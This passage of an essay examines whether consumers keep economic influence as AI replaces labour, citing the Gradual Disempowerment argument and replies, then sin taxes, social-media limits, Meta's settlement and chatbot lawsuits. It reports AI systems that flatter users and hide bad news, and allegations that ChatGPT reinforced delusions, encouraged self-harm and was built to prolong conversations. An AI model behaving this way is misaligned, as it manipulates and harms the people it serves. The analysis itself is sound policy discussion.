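An AI agent can spend only what its owner has, however well it shops. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that about 60% of national income goes to labour. Farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply coffee, and people can pay for it mainly because they work too. If AI did that work instead, the money would no longer go to workers by default.

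Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could become better than people at nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few other tasks to move to. In a simplified model they present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore not prove that consumers would keep their influence.

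They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Suppose consumers spend $70 billion in a $100 billion economy. If the economy grows to $1,000 billion and their spending doubles to $140 billion, they can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending falls from 70% to 14%. The rest might be spent on computing centres used for goals that no person cares about.

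In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet even their basic needs. This could happen if AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. If a family's income rose from $40,000 to $60,000 while the cost of its food, rent and power rose from $20,000 to $70,000, the family could no longer afford these basics, even in a booming economy.

The first outcome is harder to recognise than these figures suggest. A computing centre that designs medicines for people is serving consumers, just as a steel mill does when it supplies a car factory. Consumers lose influence only if the growing share of spending ultimately serves someone else's purposes. So the argument depends on who would own the AI systems and decide what they are for.

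### If people own the machines

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of companies and land, who are human. If the systems earn wages, developers can copy them so quickly that competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to spend. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the excess and give the money to people.

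This is a strong answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its spending power. It is much less reassuring for most consumers, as the post acknowledges in predicting that economic power will become highly concentrated. For example, a town of 100 people might have $6 million in wages, shared equally, and $4 million in profits, all going to ten of them. Those ten receive 46% of the town's income. If AI then replaces the workers and total income doubles, all of it profit, the town as a whole has twice as much to spend, but the ten receive all of it. The other 90 have only what the ten or the government give them.

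Production in this town would still follow consumers' spending, so the production sense of consumer sovereignty would hold. Votes in a market have always depended on money, but wages used to give almost everyone some. Hutt thought poor people's numbers would make up for how little each could spend, but this can't work if they have nothing to spend.

In the comments, Kulveit answered that ownership is less secure than it looks because, like taxes and benefits, it depends on a state that enforces property rights. One of his colleagues added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Kulveit also noted that people can own something in name and have little say over it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them.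 Another commenter objected that it took rebellions and executions to strip kings of their power, so people might notice and resist a similar loss.

To keep ownership broad, the post suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. At a 5% return, $1 million each would provide $50,000 a year. People could then still influence markets through their spending without earning wages. But a government would have to set this up, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

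### Refusing bad products and copying good choices

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people keep most of the money, they can constrain what AI produces by refusing to buy it. AI might write all the books and films, but people would still choose among them. Few would pay for culture that promoted their deaths, because people have a deep wish to survive.

That is plausible for extreme cases, but for ordinary ones it assumes that what AI systems show people doesn't change what they want. Kulveit objected that culture largely makes consumers what they are, so whoever produces most of it also influences what they will pay for. His example was anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but which shape what far richer readers believe. This is Galbraith's dependence effect again. Hayek's reply is weaker here, because an AI companion that talks to someone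 every day might come closer to determining what she wants than any advertisement does.

The post answers that people would own the AI systems that make culture. But shareholders in a company that sells clickbait usually want it to sell more. A commenter offered a better defence. Even if groups on the side of human interests funded only 1% of AI-made content, people who preferred that content could still choose it, as long as the funding was enough to make it about as entertaining as the rest.

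The post also argues that people learn from each other. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, it says, while those who use it well will flourish, and others will copy them. Credit card customers do learn similarly from their own late fees. But smoking took decades to decline, even though it eventually causes diseases that anyone can see. People can't copy those who avoid a harm if they can't tell who has avoided it. In the experiments on flattery, participants often called the flattering model fair, so neither they nor their friends would have seen them as victims. A student who quits TikTok alone may look worse off than one who stays, because everyone else is still on it.

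The post describes how this could go wrong. Companies sell AI that flatters people and hides bad news because buyers prefer it in the short term, and they stop offering more truthful versions that would make them look bad. The author found this more convincing than expected but still doubted that it would go very far, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and because the companies' own staff would want honest advice. The author also expected the problem to develop slowly enough for people to respond. Responding would be easier while most people still had wages to spend and did work that a government or a company needed.

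## Taxes, limits and liability when choice falls short

Governments can act before people learn from each other's mistakes. They can tax a product so that its price includes harm its buyers ignore, or limit how much people use it. Both measures are meant to bring people's choices closer to their interests. Courts can also make a company pay for the harm it does, so that a harmful design earns less even if customers keep choosing it.

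### Taxing the cost that buyers ignore

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Studying Optimal Paternalism*, wrote that economists "will and should be ignored" if they keep insisting that heroin addiction must be best for addicts because they chose it. They also worked out what a government should do when only some people have self-control problems.

The smoker with present bias gives future harm only 70% of its weight, so she counts 12 units of harm as 8.4. A tax of 3.6 makes up the difference, so she skips the cigarette worth 10 to her but still smokes the one worth 13 at a party. A tax of 2 would also have stopped the first cigarette, but only a tax of 3.6 leads her to choose correctly whatever a cigarette is worth to her.

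A smoker without present bias already counts the full 12. With the tax he counts 15.6, so he gives up a cigarette worth 13 and loses 1 unit. The tax can still help him if the government returns the money. O'Donoghue and Rabin show in *Optimal sin taxes* that taxing unhealthy goods and refunding the proceeds can make everyone better off.

Suppose Ann has present bias and could smoke five cigarettes, three worth 10 to her and two worth 20. Ben has no bias and could smoke one, worth 13. The government splits the revenue equally between them, and a unit of tax matters as much as a unit of enjoyment:

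| | No tax | Tax, no refund | Tax and refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 3.6 |

Ann stops smoking the three cigarettes that were bad for her. Ben gains because he smokes little and gets half the tax revenue. If he had five cigarettes a day, each worth 20 to him, he would smoke them all, pay 18 in tax and get back 12.6. The tax therefore hurts heavy smokers who don't regret smoking.

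Even without refunds, a small tax does more good than harm if people like Ann are reasonably common. A tax of 1 makes Ben give up only cigarettes worth between 12 and 13 to him, so he loses at most 1 on each. Ann gives up cigarettes worth between 8.4 and 9.4 to her, each of which cost her at least 2.6 more than it was worth.

The best tax rate is much harder to find. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, half the population has perfect self-control. The best tax is about 5% if the other half gives future harm 99% of its proper weight, but about 64% if they give it 90%. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that the tax on cigarettes should be at least a dollar a pack higher than if smokers were fully rational.

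In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky combined data on American households' purchases of sugary drinks with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control. They estimated that the average household would buy 31% to 37% less if it knew as much about nutrition as a dietitian and had no self-control problems. After also counting health costs that fall on others, they put the best national tax at between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce, or 12 to 25 cents on a standard can. The estimates rely on people's own reports of their self-control and assume that dietitians drink less because of what they know, not because of their tastes.

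Taxes like this change what people buy. After Philadelphia introduced a tax of 1.5 cents an ounce in 2017, sales of taxed drinks at the city's chain shops fell by 51%, or 38% after allowing for extra sales just outside the city (Roberto et al., 2019). Poorer households drink more of these products and so pay more of the tax. But Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky found that poorer households also had larger biases, so they gain more from drinking less.

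A tax would be a clumsy remedy for overuse of free apps. The Digital Addiction experiment implied that a tax of $1.09 an hour would offset temptation. At that rate, the average participant would pay about $2.34 a day to avoid a loss of 22 cents. A government could refund the money, but it would have to meter everyone's screen time to collect the tax.

### Limits that people choose for themselves

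Self-exclusion is a less intrusive remedy because it affects only people who ask for it. Gamblers who register with the British scheme GAMSTOP lose access to every licensed gambling site in the country for six months, a year or five years. They can't reverse the decision early, even if they later want to bet.

Evidence that self-exclusion works is weaker than its popularity suggests. People tend to register after a bad run, when many would have cut down anyway, so a fall in gambling afterwards is weak evidence that self-exclusion caused it. People also often gamble while excluded. In a Swedish survey, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020), 38% of online gamblers who had used the national scheme said they had done so.

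Companies rarely offer limits as strict as these. Meta's August 2026 settlement with American states requires it to impose several limits on teenagers. ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reports that adults will be able to set individual controls such as time reminders, but not to opt into the teenagers' settings as a whole. Allcott and colleagues discuss requiring apps to build in time limits, which would help adults who want stricter limits and leave everyone else alone.

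### Limits set by default

The settlement with Meta is the largest attempt so far to limit social media use by default. Instagram and Facebook must cut off users under 18 after two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The two hours cover both apps together, and the apps must also interrupt users after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, according to the Illinois Attorney General. A judge approved the agreement the day the parties filed it and gave Meta six months to make the changes (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). It is therefore too early to measure their effect.

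In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default daily limit of one hour, which they could extend by entering a passcode. The limit cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to company documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in 2024. Changing a default had a large effect on retirement savings because few employees felt strongly enough to undo it. But a teenager halfway through a video wants to keep watching, and typing a passcode takes seconds. Meta's limit should have more effect than TikTok's because a teenager has to persuade a parent to change it.

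From 2011 to 2021, South Korea tried something close to the night block, barring children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy* (2018), in the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, found that the law made no practically significant difference to how much the targeted teenagers used the internet. They could play on a parent's account or do something else online.

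American teenagers could likewise move to TikTok when Instagram locks them out. Adults in the Digital Addiction experiment used other apps for about half the time they saved. Meta (2026) argues that its limits will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. If comparable terms cover its rivals, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform. A teenager who divides her time among several platforms could still spend hours a day on them.

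A limit that covers everyone, unlike an individual limit, also lets users log off without missing what their friends are doing online. If all of a girl's friends have to log off at midnight, she can go to bed without missing their conversations. In the college experiment, the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. A shared limit can therefore help even people with good self-control.

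Other parts of the settlement depend on teenagers' own choices. Teenagers get the usual personalised feed unless they ask for a non-personalised one. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that few users change their defaults and many dislike chronological feeds anyway. She would rather let people build a feed from topics they choose.

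### Age limits

Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring the main platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The government reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. Many of these accounts must have been duplicates or unused, because Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The removals show that companies acted on the law, but they don't measure how many children stopped using social media or whether those children were better off.

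An age limit avoids some of the difficulty of judging adults' choices, because few people think that a 12-year-old is the best judge of her own welfare. It still burdens adults, who may have to prove their age. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Jackson that the checks in Meta's settlement would force the company to collect more data on all its users. A ban also takes away what some children value most, such as contact with others who share a rare illness.

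### Making companies pay for harm

Liability leaves a company to decide how to avoid doing harm, whereas a limit specifies what the company must change. Suppose that each year a feature earns a company $2 per teenager and does $1,000 of harm to one teenager in 200. The average harm is $5 per teenager, which is more than the company earns. If it had to compensate every victim, it would remove the feature. But if only one victim in ten wins a case, the company expects to pay 50 cents per teenager and keeps the feature. Courts can close the gap with punitive damages, which here would have to be nine times the compensation.

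On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction case to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation. Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports a further $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, and says the suit accused both companies of failing to warn users of the risks.

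American law shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

The verdict concerns one woman, and an appeal court may overturn it. It doesn't show that the average user is harmed, and jurors who heard only from someone in distress had no reason to weigh her losses against other people's enjoyment. Six million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, but thousands of similar cases are pending, and a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion.

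Companies can settle those cases before a jury hears them. The next Los Angeles case began on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* (2026). Meta settled with an 18-year-old plaintiff during jury selection, but her claim and a 16-year-old girl's claim against Snap went ahead, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026).

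The state attorneys general also settled eight days into their trial. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and its chief executive never had to testify. It agreed to pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, according to Scientific American. Jackson puts the cost of the whole settlement at about three months' profit. Spread over a decade, that is about 2.5% of annual profit, so the changes to the product may matter more than the money. Because the trial ended early, the public also lost evidence about what the company knew, which could have helped parents and future buyers.

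### Rules and lawsuits for chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They also need a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referring them to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

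These rules address the worst dangers but do little about the reasons people overuse chatbots. In the experiments on flattery, whether participants thought advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference, so a label is unlikely to protect users from flattery. A reminder every three hours comes late for someone who meant to chat for ten minutes. An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted reward tactics that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

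States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida on 1 June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida alleges ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and that the state wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

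According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), those eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was and failed to protect vulnerable users. They say the chatbot gave dangerous medical guidance, encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and fostered emotional dependence. Arizona adds that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations. OpenAI replies that it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

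The suits contain two different complaints. Iowa's relies on a consumer fraud law, and a believer in consumer sovereignty can easily support it, since people can't choose well if a seller misleads them about safety. Arizona's complaint about simulated compassion goes further, because if users know exactly what they are getting and still like a warm chatbot, a court that objects has to decide that warmth is bad for them.

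### Who decides what people really want

The economist Robert Sugden rejects that kind of decision even when an economist makes it with good data. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that economists who correct people's choices imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside each real one. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. An economist who wants to help him has to say which he truly prefers. But even someone who reasoned perfectly might want cake more when he sees it first. The man may have no hidden ranking of the two, in which case the economist's claim about his "true" preference is only an opinion.

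In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden therefore judges markets by the opportunities they give people. He argues that it is good for someone to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, as long as she is willing to pay for it. She takes responsibility for her choices, including the ones she later regrets. A woman who plans to skip dessert and then orders it may have changed her mind, and nobody else is entitled to side with her earlier self.

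This is a powerful objection to the tax of 3.6, which treats the smoker's plan as correct and her craving as an error. It is much weaker against self-exclusion, where the person herself chooses to be held to her earlier plan. Sugden doubts that many people want such constraints. The small number of Filipino smokers who signed savings contracts supports his view, but the phone users who kept their time limits for months do not. His principle is also hard to apply to the TikTok trap, because each student is free to leave TikTok but none can choose a campus without it. It was never meant for children, who aren't yet responsible for their choices in the way adults are.

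### What regulators know and whom they serve

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman accept, for the sake of argument, that true preferences exist, and ask how a regulator could find them. They list what the regulator would need to know, including how strong each bias is, how it varies between people and what people already do to control it. A smoker who never keeps cigarettes at home already offsets part of her bias, so a tax based on the full bias would overcorrect.

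Biases can also offset each other. Suppose the smoker thinks a cigarette does 16 units of harm when it does 12. Her present bias makes her count this as 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, so her two mistakes almost cancel. Adding a tax of 3.6 brings the total to 14.8, and she gives up the party cigarette, which she would have been right to smoke because it is worth 13 to her and does 12 units of harm.

Defenders of taxes can reply that setting the tax at zero is also a guess, and is right only if people have no bias, which is hard to believe about cigarettes. Since a small tax does little harm to people without a bias, a regulator can do some good without knowing the exact size of the bias. But this is little help in setting a large tax, as the jump from 5% to 64% in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example shows. Rizzo and Whitman's argument therefore seems to me a better reason for modest taxes and reversible limits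 than for doing nothing.

Regulators have biases too. Edward Glaeser argues in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that consumers suffer from their own bad decisions, while an official who misjudges what is good for other people loses almost nothing. Persuading a few officials also costs a company less than persuading millions of customers. Governments may also profit from the habits they are supposed to restrain, as states do when they run lotteries or tax sports betting.

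Companies can also use regulation against their competitors. When the biggest American cigarette companies settled with 46 states in 1998, the agreement reduced their payments if they lost market share to companies that hadn't signed. A state could avoid the reduction by making those competitors pay into escrow, so the states had a financial reason to protect the cigarette companies they had sued.

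Similarly, under its settlement, Meta will pay another $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept one-hour limits, night-time protections and age checks, and each match the payment. Meta would then lose fewer teenagers to its rivals, and the states would receive more money. Smaller platforms might struggle if the same rules became law, because an age-checking system costs a lot to build however few users it covers. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told the Associated Press that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm".

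None of this proves that the rules are bad for teenagers. Common limits would benefit Meta, but they would also stop children from moving to another app at the two-hour mark. More troubling, the people under the limits had no part in the negotiations. Critics cited by Jackson say courts would have ruled such changes unconstitutional if a law or court order had required them. Because Meta agreed to the changes, Ruane doubts that even users whose speech the settlement restricts could challenge it.

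Meta's two-hour limit expires after five years unless its rivals adopt similar terms. The settlement creates a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing. If the foundation compares teenagers whose parents lifted the limit with similar teenagers whose parents kept it, the states could choose the next limit with better evidence than they had for this one.
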